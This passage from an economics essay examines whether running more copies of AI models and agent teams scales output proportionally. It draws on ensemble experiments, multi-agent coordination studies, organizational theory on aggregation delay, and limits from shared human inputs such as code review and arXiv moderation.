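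The experiment compared four kinds of team. In the first, every instance ran the same model with the same instructions. In the second, the instances still ran the same model, but each had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The third mixed the three models but gave them all the same instructions, and the fourth varied both the model and the persona.

| Team | Instances needed to match 16 identical ones, voting | Best accuracy, voting | Instances needed to match 16 identical ones, debating | Best accuracy, debating |
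|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Accuracy in teams of identical instances stopped rising at about four instances, and in some cases larger teams did worse. Two voters with different models and personas were right 67.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical ones. The varied teams kept improving up to about eight instances.

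Yang and colleagues explain this by counting effective channels, meaning sources of evidence that do not repeat each other. In their theory, each new channel has a probability α of supplying a missing piece of evidence, so after K channels at most (1 − α)^K of the initial uncertainty remains. If α is 0.5, two channels leave at most a quarter of the uncertainty and four leave at most a sixteenth. An instance that repeats another's reasoning does not increase K. Even distinct channels add less and less, because a team can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than there was at the start.

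The estimated number of channels is based on how much the instances' written reasoning overlapped. On a set of science questions, voting teams of identical instances averaged 1.2 channels and the most varied voting teams averaged 1.5, while accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. The measure records differences in wording and approach, whether or not they help. In the debating teams, personas raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35, but accuracy fell slightly. Variety helped mainly when the instances reached the right answer in different ways.

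An owner can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. The models had only 7 to 8 billion weights each, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether larger models or longer tasks would give the same result. The score for identical teams is also an average over the three models, so a mixed team that scores above it might still score below sixteen copies of the best model.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus, on 42 tasks. Judges who compared the answers of identical instances declared a tie in all 756 cases. When a panel of judges picked the best answer from each team, the varied team beat a single instance of Opus 81% of the time, but the identical team did so only 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The differences shrank by 53% to 67% when judges who had not helped pick the answers did the scoring.

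Repeated attempts with one model can sometimes be useful despite the ties. Many of the tasks had no single right answer, so judges may have overlooked small differences. In mathematics or programming, a small difference can decide whether an answer is correct, which is why repeated sampling can replace some training compute.

Variety also has a drawback, because a mixed team usually includes some weaker models. Suppose the best single model's answers average 7 points out of 10, while a mixed team's answers average 6 but the best answer in each set averages 9. An owner who picks at random from the mixed team averages 6, which is worse than using the single model. To beat 7, the owner has to recognize good answers well enough to close more than a third of the gap between 6 and 9. Maryanskyy and colleagues found that picking one answer worked far better than blending them all. A blended answer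 beat the single model only 18% of the time.

### Generating ideas in groups

Identical answers are less of a concern when an owner wants many different ideas rather than a single correct answer. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this case with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a group of instances discussed a topic and then wrote one proposal. The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. Experts who judged which of two sets was more varied agreed with the score 87% of the time.

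As the groups grew from three instances to seven, the score per instance fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only roughly 6%, from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues checked whether the groups had exhausted the ideas available on each topic and concluded that they had not. They attribute the decline to discussion among the instances, which they say drew each group toward the same proposals.

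Variety also depended on the roles assigned to the instances. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, though the experts' proposals were rated somewhat higher in quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. Groups led by a senior expert produced about as little variety as groups with no assigned roles. Giving instances different job titles can therefore make their proposals more alike.

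These results cover only one use of a second workforce, which is to make each discussion larger. Each session produced one proposal regardless of its size, so the seven-instance groups used more computing power but did not write more proposals. An owner could instead use the second workforce to hold twice as many separate sessions. Chen and colleagues recommend preserving independence and disagreement, which would favor this approach. Doubling the sessions would not double the number of distinct ideas if they kept arriving at the same ones, and a varied set of proposals may still contain few that would succeed.

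### Thousands of separate problems

OpenAI spread its effort across problems in a mathematics project that it published in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing power for most results at about three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

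These problems are separable tasks, so correlation between instances matters much less. If every instance has the same blind spot in geometry, the operation will fail on many geometry problems, but a proof in algebra doesn't lose value because another instance used a similar method to prove something in number theory.

If a second workforce of the same size received another 4,000 problems of equal difficulty and interest, it should produce about 372 more groups of results. The replication argument fully applies here, but the owner would have to find such problems. Results also differ greatly in importance, so twice as many may not be twice as valuable.

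Sending the second workforce back to the original list would give a less certain return. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group of results settles one problem, which leaves about 3,600 unsolved. A second attempt by the same model would settle roughly another 340 if success on each attempt depended on independent luck, with the same odds for every problem, but almost none if the model had failed because it lacked the necessary ideas. One run over the list is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

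OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, had the same structure on a smaller scale. It presents solutions to ten problems in fields ranging from group theory to cryptography. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. The model that found the solutions also wrote each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This checking makes it much easier for an owner to run many instances, because it identifies the correct proofs without a panel of judges.

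### Different seeds, prompts and tools

An owner with one shared problem can try to make the copies less alike. The simplest way is to rely on random sampling. Serving software usually picks each token partly at random, so two instances with the same weights and instructions can reason differently. The identical teams in the experiments by Yang and colleagues must already have varied in this way, because a vote among identical answers would give the same result at any team size. The plateau at about four instances therefore occurred with random sampling as the only source of variation.

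Training an ensemble of models with different random seeds, as Kim and colleagues did, also varies the weights. But the owner has to pay for another training run, which copying was supposed to avoid. The variety may also be smaller in large models, given the late convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

Varying the prompts adds almost no expense. In the voting teams of Yang and colleagues, personas alone raised the best accuracy by only half a percentage point, while different models alone raised it by six. Combining them raised it by more than eleven, so a persona seems to help more when it is not the only difference. Even in these teams, accuracy rose only from 67.7% with two varied voters to 76.9% with the best larger team, which is far from doubling.

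Tools could matter more than personas, although neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested the two separately. Instances with the same weights have the same learned knowledge, so an error in it is likely to appear in all of their answers. If one instance searches a legal database, another runs a calculation and a third reads the company's letters, each has evidence that the weights do not contain, so their errors should be less correlated. This gain lasts only while the owner can find new sources, because a second instance that searches the same database mostly finds the same documents.

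Prompts can do more if they give each instance a different part of the problem. Suppose 100 instances are looking for the one mistake in a 1,000-page contract. If they all read the whole contract, they are likely to overlook the same things. If each reads ten pages, they finish much sooner, and a second site with another 100 instances reduces the share to five pages each. Dividing the contract turns one shared problem into many separable tasks, so the second workforce again does as much work as the first. This division fails if the mistake is a conflict between a clause on page 3 and another on page 800. No instance that reads only five pages can find it, so the instances have to exchange what they have read, which takes additional time and computing power.

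## Copying the managers: coordination among many instances

The managing instance at the hypothetical site assigns 1,000 contracts a day to 100 workers. A second site with its own managing instance can do the same without the two managers communicating, provided the contracts are unrelated. But if the sites' work has to fit together, someone must make decisions for both. Economists have long suspected that such decisions limit how large a firm can grow.

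### One manager, one brain

Alfred Marshall compared firms to the trees of a forest, which grow until age weakens them. He thought a firm declined when its founder lost energy and less able people took over. John Hicks, in *Value and Capital* (1939), pointed to the growing difficulty of managing and controlling a larger firm. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) quotes a stricter version of the argument, which Nicholas Kaldor published in 1934. Kaldor argued that coordination means comparing each decision with all the others, so every decision must "pass through a single brain", which a firm cannot enlarge even if it hires more workers and buys more machines.

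The standard reply, which Kimball makes in *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale*, is that in that case the firm has not doubled one of its inputs, the manager. A reader offered franchising as a counterexample, since a chain with 2,000 locations sells them to local owners so that each has someone who cares about it. Kimball welcomed this as an example of replication, since the chain has found a way to add owners along with its other inputs.

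Kaldor would not have accepted this reply. He thought that a firm could not increase its coordinating ability in proportion to its other inputs, so doubling the number of managers would not double that ability. A second manager who compares half of the decisions with one another has not compared them with the other half.

### Copying the chief executive

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that an AI firm could avoid the managerial limit. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. But Google could run as many copies of an AI version of him as it had chips for, and the copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from what the copies saw, and Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running it.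 He calls the essay casual speculation and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

A firm that could copy its managers would not have to promote less able ones as it grew, because each copy would be as good as the first. Patel also expects the copies to share the firm's aims and to communicate with almost no misunderstanding, by exchanging their internal representations instead of words. If he is right, a large AI firm would not need the detailed contracts that people write when they distrust each other. But he expects a worse conflict between AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing about it.

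The volume of reports is unlikely to overwhelm an AI manager. Suppose ten sites together finish 10,000 contracts a day and send a 1,000-token report on each contract, or 10 million tokens in total. One of DeepSeek's 32-chip prefill groups processes about 129,000 input tokens per second, so it could process all the reports in under 80 seconds.

Combining what the copies have read is harder. Although copies share their weights, each has only its own reading from that day. If ten copies of the manager each follow a different site, each knows about only that site, and combining their knowledge takes further time. Patel suggests merging the copies' experience to solve this, but he does not estimate how long a merger would take.

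Patel also doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because some work is cheaper to organize internally than through the market, which implies that cheaper internal coordination should make firms larger. But Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, thinks internal plans need an outside test, such as profit and loss, and that a very large firm could become insulated from that test.

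### Forecasting a total

Van Zandt and Radner wrote about human organizations, but their model is the strongest reason to doubt that copying managers is enough, because the firm in it can already have as many managers as it wants. The firm has n sales offices, each with changing demand. In every period it sets its total output, so it has to forecast total demand across the offices. It loses money if it makes too much or too little.

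They compare two versions of this problem. In the first, information about each office may be costly, but the firm can process it instantly. In the second, information is free, but processing it takes time. Since a manager can combine only so many figures at once, any forecast can include only a limited number of recent figures, even if thousands of managers share the work.

They illustrate the limit with firms that choose between projects. If each of 16 firms has to pick the better of two projects, 16 managers can finish in one period by ranking one pair each. If the firms merge and want the best 16 of all 32 projects, the managers have to compare projects across pairs, which takes more than four periods.

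Three effects determine the returns to scale in the forecasting problem.

- Diversification raises them. If demand varies independently at each office, the surprises partly cancel. With four offices that each typically differ from their forecast by 10 units, the total typically differs by 20 units instead of 40.
- Shared information, which Van Zandt and Radner call the Arrow effect after the economist Kenneth Arrow, also raises them. If sales at one office help to predict sales at another, a larger firm can spread the cost of its forecasts over more offices.
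- Aggregation delay lowers them. When managers use a recent figure from one office, they have less time for recent figures from the others.

The outcome depends on how costly errors are and how demand is related across offices. "Limited size" in the table means that above some size, the firm would do better to split up.

| Cost of an error | Demand at the offices | Costly data, instant processing | Free data, slow processing |
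|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the total error | Partly shared surprises | Limited size | Limited size |
| Square of the total error | Independent | Constant returns | Limited size |
| Depends on the average error per office | A common trend plus noise | Increasing returns | Increasing returns |
| Depends on the average error per office | General case | No limit on size | One-office firms are best in one example |

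The second row shows most clearly why the replication argument fails when processing is slow. With instant processing, a firm with n offices can copy the data collection of a one-office firm n times and add up the n forecasts. Its cost per office is the same as the small firm's, so returns are constant. With slow processing, each division can still copy the small firm, but this produces only the division's own forecast. Someone has to combine the forecasts, and by the time the total is ready, the data behind it are older than the data a small firm would use. As the firm grows, most of its data become so old that forecasting is hardly better than guessing the average.

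The divisions do not interfere with each other, so additivity holds for their separate forecasts. But the firm needs a single forecast of the total, and running the divisions side by side does not produce one.

In the third row, returns increase even though processing is slow. If demand at every office follows one national trend, a firm with 100 offices can take a one-office firm's forecast and multiply it by 100. The larger firm needs no extra data, so it has no extra delay, and it spreads the same cost over more offices. Van Zandt and Radner call this imitating a small firm rather than replicating it. An AI operation in this position would barely need to copy its manager, because the forecast is nonrival and one instance could make it for every site.

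### Adding up 16 reports

In a simplified version of their model, adding two numbers takes a manager one step, and there are always enough managers to do every possible addition at once. Adding up eight reports takes three steps, because the managers reduce them to four sums, then two, then one. Sixteen reports take four steps.

Suppose also that the reported quantities are independent of each other, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step earlier. After d steps the correlation has fallen to 0.9^d. The share of the variance in the current total that the old total explains is the square of this correlation:

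share explained = (0.9^d)² = 0.81^d

| Reports | Steps | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 53% |
| 16 | 4 | 43% |
| 64 | 6 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 12% |

A firm that grows from 8 reports to 16, and also doubles its managers, gets a worse forecast. Two separate firms with 8 reports each would stay at 53%. Adding a few fresh reports at the last step would not help on average, because it would delay the other reports further.

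Unlike adding managers, improving them can reduce the number of steps. If a manager could combine 100 reports in one step, 10,000 reports would take only two steps, and the total would explain 66% of the variance. Making each step faster helps even more. If each step took a hundredth of the time, the original total would explain about 99% of the variance with 16 reports and 98% with 1,024.

AI managers are likely to have both advantages over human ones, so aggregation delay may hardly matter when they track something that changes slowly, such as the weekly demand for contract checks. Their advantage is smaller when they track other instances, because those workers change a shared program or plan at machine speed, and a manager running on the same kind of chips is no faster than they are.

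### Delegating decisions

Van Zandt and Radner allow only two arrangements: one central decision, or separate firms that do not coordinate at all. Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, studies the cases in between. A head office divides a resource, such as a budget, among divisions, which divide their shares among smaller units, and so on down to the "shops" that use it. The head office works with broad but old information. Each lower office has a narrower view but more recent information. The age of the head office's information is

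L = µ(αh + log n)

where n is the number of shops, h is the number of levels of management, µ measures how long managers take over each operation, and α sets a fixed delay at every level. Delay therefore grows much more slowly than the organization does.

With delegation, delay alone need not limit the size of the organization. Two independent hierarchies can always gain something by accepting a common head office, as long as its managers work for free. If the managers have to be paid, size is limited, because the head office's information becomes less valuable as the organization grows and is eventually worth less than the managers' wages.

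The formula partly supports Patel. If managers become twice as fast, µ halves, and an organization can grow from 1,000 shops to a million without increasing L, provided each office keeps the same number of subordinates. This growth doubles both terms in the brackets, and halving µ exactly offsets that. AI could also make managers cheaper, which would raise the limit on size.

The effect of delay depends on how fast managers work relative to how fast their environment changes. If both become twice as fast, the managers' information is no more up to date than before, although processing it costs less. Van Zandt and Radner mention this possibility for information technology in general, since a firm's competitors can buy it too. Copying a manager does not change µ. Reducing µ requires faster chips or a model that needs fewer steps.

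### Dividing a fixed budget

Experiments with AI agents, meaning instances that work in many steps and use tools, can show how much is lost to coordination in practice. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

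Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results only at the end. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the results. In a decentralized team, the agents communicate directly with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents communicate directly.

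| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

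The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could look into regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations. The Minecraft tasks did not divide this way. To build one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the agent doing the crafting could already see both. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

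The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, not how often the teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks overall, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of about 53%. Centralized teams failed about as often as single agents, probably because the orchestrator caught some mistakes before they reached the final answer.

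None of these results measures returns to scale, because Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing, about 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member of a larger team had less to work with. The experiment measures the effect of dividing a fixed budget, as if a firm had replaced one full-time employee with four who each worked two hours a day. To test returns to scale, they would have had to give a team of four at least four times a single agent's budget.

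One result suggests that even a team whose budget grew in proportion to its size would have less left for the task itself. The number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, grew faster than the number of agents. By the study's fitted formula, going from five agents to ten roughly triples the turns. However, the formula is based mostly on small teams with very different structures, and the largest team had nine agents.

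In the study's web research tasks, centralized teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. An owner who can afford only a few instances of its best model may therefore get more from using them as workers than as managers.

These findings may not carry over to newer models or other kinds of work. The first version of the study had 180 configurations and four task sets, and its statistical model explained about 51% of the variation in performance. With six task sets, that share fell to 37%.

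### Larger teams with larger budgets

Other studies have let the computing grow with the number of agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled teams from 10 agents to 20 in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. The more capable models generally produced more in total, but each agent became less efficient. OpenAI's o3 fell from 44.6% to 18.4% on the study's efficiency measure, and GPT-5-mini from 95.1% to 30.3%. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency per agent rose at first as teams grew, then declined as coordination took up more of the work. Returns to scale can therefore shift from increasing to decreasing as a team grows within the same setting.

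*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested coordination in teams of 2 to 100 agents. In teams of 50 and 100, where an agent can no longer keep track of all the others, the models tested largely failed to coordinate, even with up to 100 rounds of communication. The study ran each configuration only once, so its individual results are uncertain. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* (Tyson, 2026) describes a more open-ended test in which teams of 50 agents became paralyzed by their own bureaucracy.

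Better organization can raise these limits. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, attributes much of the trouble to central coordinators and direct messages, which give each agent more to read as the group grows. When agents coordinated through a shared medium instead, adding more of them improved performance on all four kinds of task up to at least eight agents. The system continued to scale up to 128 agents and kept working when some dropped out. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026), at the software company Cursor, compared an older and a newer system for coordinating agents as they built a database program from scratch, and the newer one achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost. So a large team may do badly because it is poorly organized, which Kimball would not count as decreasing returns.

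### Teams of hundreds and thousands

The largest teams have mostly worked on software and mathematics. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, agents wrote a program that translates code into machine instructions. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, by Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), agents translated a graduate mathematics textbook into Lean, the proof-checking language. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, by Martin and colleagues (2026), describes a team of agents at Anthropic that wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a fourth team's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and its proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics'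 hardest* (2026) reports that team's size.

| Source | Agents | Result | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 16, in nearly 2,000 sessions | Compiler of 100,000 lines that can build Linux | $20,000 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 30,000 in total | All 340 main definitions and theorems of a 500-page book | One week, about $100,000 |
| Martin and colleagues | 1,000 | Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 28.7 hours |
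| TechSpot | 10,000 | Proof about the Navier–Stokes equations | 88 hours |

These results show that very large teams can finish a joint project, despite the doubts that the smaller experiments might have raised. No one reports the same job done with half as many agents, so we can't tell how much the other half added.

The closest thing to a comparison is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had already proved in Lean in September 2026. That proof took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The 1,000 agents in November were about nine times as fast and used a third as many tokens. But they ran a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so team size explains only part of the difference.

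Both Fermat projects depended on a shared record of the work. Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of one another's work. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, the remedy was a tree that linked 29,500 intermediate theorems and let agents search for existing results instead of proving them again. Anthropic adds that each theorem's statement and proof were in separate files, which sped up checking. The November team had only a general-purpose database, which the agents used to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

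That team had one lead and 999 helpers, so the operation did not need to copy its manager. The lead split up the problem and assigned the parts. The helpers coordinated much of the remaining work through the database, and Lean checked every proof, so the lead did not have to. A project like this can run with little coordination from the single brain that Kaldor described.

Shared inputs caused more trouble than the lead did. When Martin and colleagues ran about 100 agents on one machine, more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. Gloeckle and colleagues' eight machines shared one file system, and its limited bandwidth sometimes made jobs fail.

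Their most revealing bottleneck was the queue for merging finished work into the shared code. The system tested and merged one contribution at a time, so agents often had to wait. Other changes could make a contribution incompatible before it reached the front, and its agent then had to fix it and queue again. This is Van Zandt and Radner's aggregation delay, except that the agents themselves cause the changes. More agents would have lengthened the queue and changed the code faster. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest testing contributions in batches, as the developers of Lean's main mathematical library already do.

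Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from experiments with agent teams that extra agents mainly save time, and that their help in solving harder problems diminishes very quickly. He also reports that OpenAI at one point used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This doesn't test copying, because the chips for experiments and the researchers' own time did not also grow 124-fold. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large team of agents can solve a very hard problem, but not whether 1,000 agents could have solved it with more time.

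### Running the copies apart

An owner can avoid most of these costs by keeping the copies apart. Kimball recommends this for human firms because the number of pairs of employees who could talk to each other grows roughly with the square of the staff. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs and a group of 200 has 19,900, while two separate groups of 100 have 9,900 in total, exactly twice as many as one group. He therefore defends "siloing", in which people communicate a lot within their group and much less with other groups. He would keep contact between groups only where its likely benefits exceed its costs.

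Running the two hypothetical sites completely separately restores the minimum output implied by the replication argument, which is 2,000 tasks a day. Evidence about large teams does not contradict this, because the owner is running two small teams.

Van Zandt and Radner accept that a large firm could copy several small ones in this way, but point out that it would then be several small firms. Common ownership doesn't make them one firm, just as two companies with the same shareholders are still two companies. In the example with 16 reports, separation gives the owner two forecasts, each explaining 53% of the variance in its own half. Nothing is lost if each half can act on its own forecast, but if the owner needs the total, someone has to add the two forecasts together, which brings back the delay.

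Whether copies that run apart are good enough therefore depends on the goal. Contract checks, translations and proofs of unrelated theorems need no joint decision. Other goals do:

- Dividing one limited resource. If 20 lawyers are available to review the most doubtful contracts from both sites, someone has to compare contracts across the sites, as with the best 16 of 32 projects.
- Matching a total. A company that makes one product for many markets has to set its output by their combined demand.
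- Making one consistent thing. Two teams can write two programs without talking, but two halves of one program have to work together.
- Dealing with one outside party. If both sites negotiate with the same supplier, they may outbid each other or make promises that conflict.

Some of these goals need a joint decision only at the start or the end. The parts of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem have to fit together, but an intermediate theorem remains true while the others are being proved. Doubling the number of parts may add another round of assembly, which takes some time but doesn't make the earlier work worthless. This is one reason mathematics suits large teams. Another is that Lean can check the parts separately.

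Delay does more damage when a decision has to keep up with a changing situation. Suppose the 2,000 contracts at the two sites all belong to a company the owner wants to buy. If the owner needs a single estimate of what the company owes, each site can add up its half, and combining the two figures takes a moment. But if rival bidders change their offers every few minutes, and each new offer changes which contracts matter, the sites have to keep exchanging results and revising a common plan. The second site may then add less than the first did, even with an identical manager.

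## Inputs that are not copied, and copying the suppliers as well

To check whether an AI operation has been fully copied, its owner can list everything the first site used and mark each item that the second site will have to share. The sites can share a nonrival item, such as the design of a cooling system, without harm, but sharing a rival one, such as the time of 20 lawyers who review doubtful contracts, leaves less for each site.

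### More boats and more trains

Besides its example of North Sea fishing boats, the HET Website cites the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote in 1896 about the railways out of Paris. If the railway companies double the number of lines, each train carries fewer passengers because Paris has no more people than before. A complete copy would need a second Paris with its own passengers. An AI operation can run short both of customers, like the trains, and of inputs, like the boats.

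For the invented site with 1,000 chips, the list would include these inputs:

| Input | What the first site uses | What the second site needs |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | A building and enough power for 1,000 chips | The same again, or spare capacity at the first site |
| Chip-factory capacity | 1,000 chips | Another 1,000, which the factory may have promised to someone else |
| Customers | 1,000 contracts a day | Another 1,000, different from the first |
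| Legal permission | A permit to operate | Nothing, if the permit covers any number of sites; otherwise a second permit |
| Human review | 20 lawyers | Another 20 lawyers |

The result depends on how long the owner can wait. A chip factory that has sold all of this year's output is a fixed input this year, but its owner may be able to build a second factory within a few years. Building work cannot produce a permit, however. If the second 1,000 chips merely cost more than the first 1,000, the copy is more expensive but just as productive. Kimball therefore argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Decreasing Returns to Scale* that rising input prices are not decreasing returns.

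### The cost of one shared input

Let X stand for everything the owner copies and Z for the input that both sites share. Suppose that output is

Y = X^0.8 × Z^0.2

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both X and Z doubles output. Doubling X alone multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If the first site finishes 1,000 tasks a day, two sites sharing Z finish about 1,740. Ten sites finish about 6,310, and the tenth adds only about 510. To double output without more of Z, the owner needs about 2.4 times as much of everything else.

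This penalty is much smaller than in the square-root example, where ten sites finished only about 3,160 tasks. The formula is also optimistic, because it allows enough X to make up for any shortage of Z. More chips may partly replace human reviewers, for example by checking each contract several times, but they cannot replace a missing permit.

### More code, but not many more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens when AI greatly increases one input to software while people still do much of the remaining work. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Between 2022 and 2025, the developers adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer supervises; and autonomous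 agents, which take a whole task and return a finished change.

People often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same calendar week one year earlier. This also reduced the risk that the comparison group was secretly using the same tools. When they applied the method to two coding products without AI, they found much smaller effects.

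| What the developers produced | Multiple of the previous amount, with all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

The figure for releases is the least certain. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so they dropped out of that comparison. The autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, so the estimate leaves them out. Results also varied by product, from almost no increase in releases for two interactive agents to 29% for Claude Code. But the decline from the top of the table to the bottom is far too large for these problems to explain.

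The study also covers four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome browser extension store. People's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. Like the railway companies in Paris, developers were offering more to roughly the same number of customers. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were worse or people had not found them yet.

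### When extra chips cannot replace the missing input

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the previous stage produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function and 0 when inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues get the best fit with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort of reviewing and combining it.

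Demirer and colleagues fitted these two numbers to the autocomplete results. Starting from the measured 228% increase in lines of code and applying the formula at each of the five later stages gives about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. This agreement is not independent evidence for the model, which they call highly stylized, but it shows that a few stages of human work can absorb most of a very large gain.

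The same formula shows how much the result for the AI sites depends on substitution. The table holds Z fixed and sets θ to 0.8, so the column for an elasticity of 1 matches the earlier formula.

| X multiplied by | Output, elasticity of 1 | Output, elasticity of 0.5 | Output, elasticity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.74 times | 1.67 times | 1.49 times |
| 10 | 6.3 times | 3.6 times | 1.71 times |
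| 100 | 39.8 times | 4.8 times | 1.71 times |
| No limit | No limit | 5 times | 1.71 times |

With an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited number of sites would produce less than two sites do with an elasticity of 1. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3, so θ × A^ρ shrinks toward zero as A grows. That leaves only the term 1 − θ, which is 0.2, so output can never exceed 0.2^(−1/3), or 1.71 times the original amount.

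The ceiling can rise as AI takes over later stages. Autonomous agents, which submit their own changes for review, increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. If AI could do all the reviewing, an owner could copy the reviewers along with everything else.

The history of automation suggests that such a change would be worth more than additional machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less between then and 2023, even with the same improvements in machines.

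### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, offers a case in which both permission and human review are scarce. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its procedures. The site had received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

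arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and AI had not increased their number or their hours. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with poor papers, so good papers by other authors could wait days or weeks. Additivity fails here because one producer's output directly delays another's.

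Suppose an AI operation writes ten papers a month but relies on one person to submit them, who can post only two. Adding a second operation that relies on the same person doubles the number of papers written but not the number posted. If the second operation has its own submitter, the two together can post four. Even then, they share the same moderators, who would have to work faster or leave other papers waiting.

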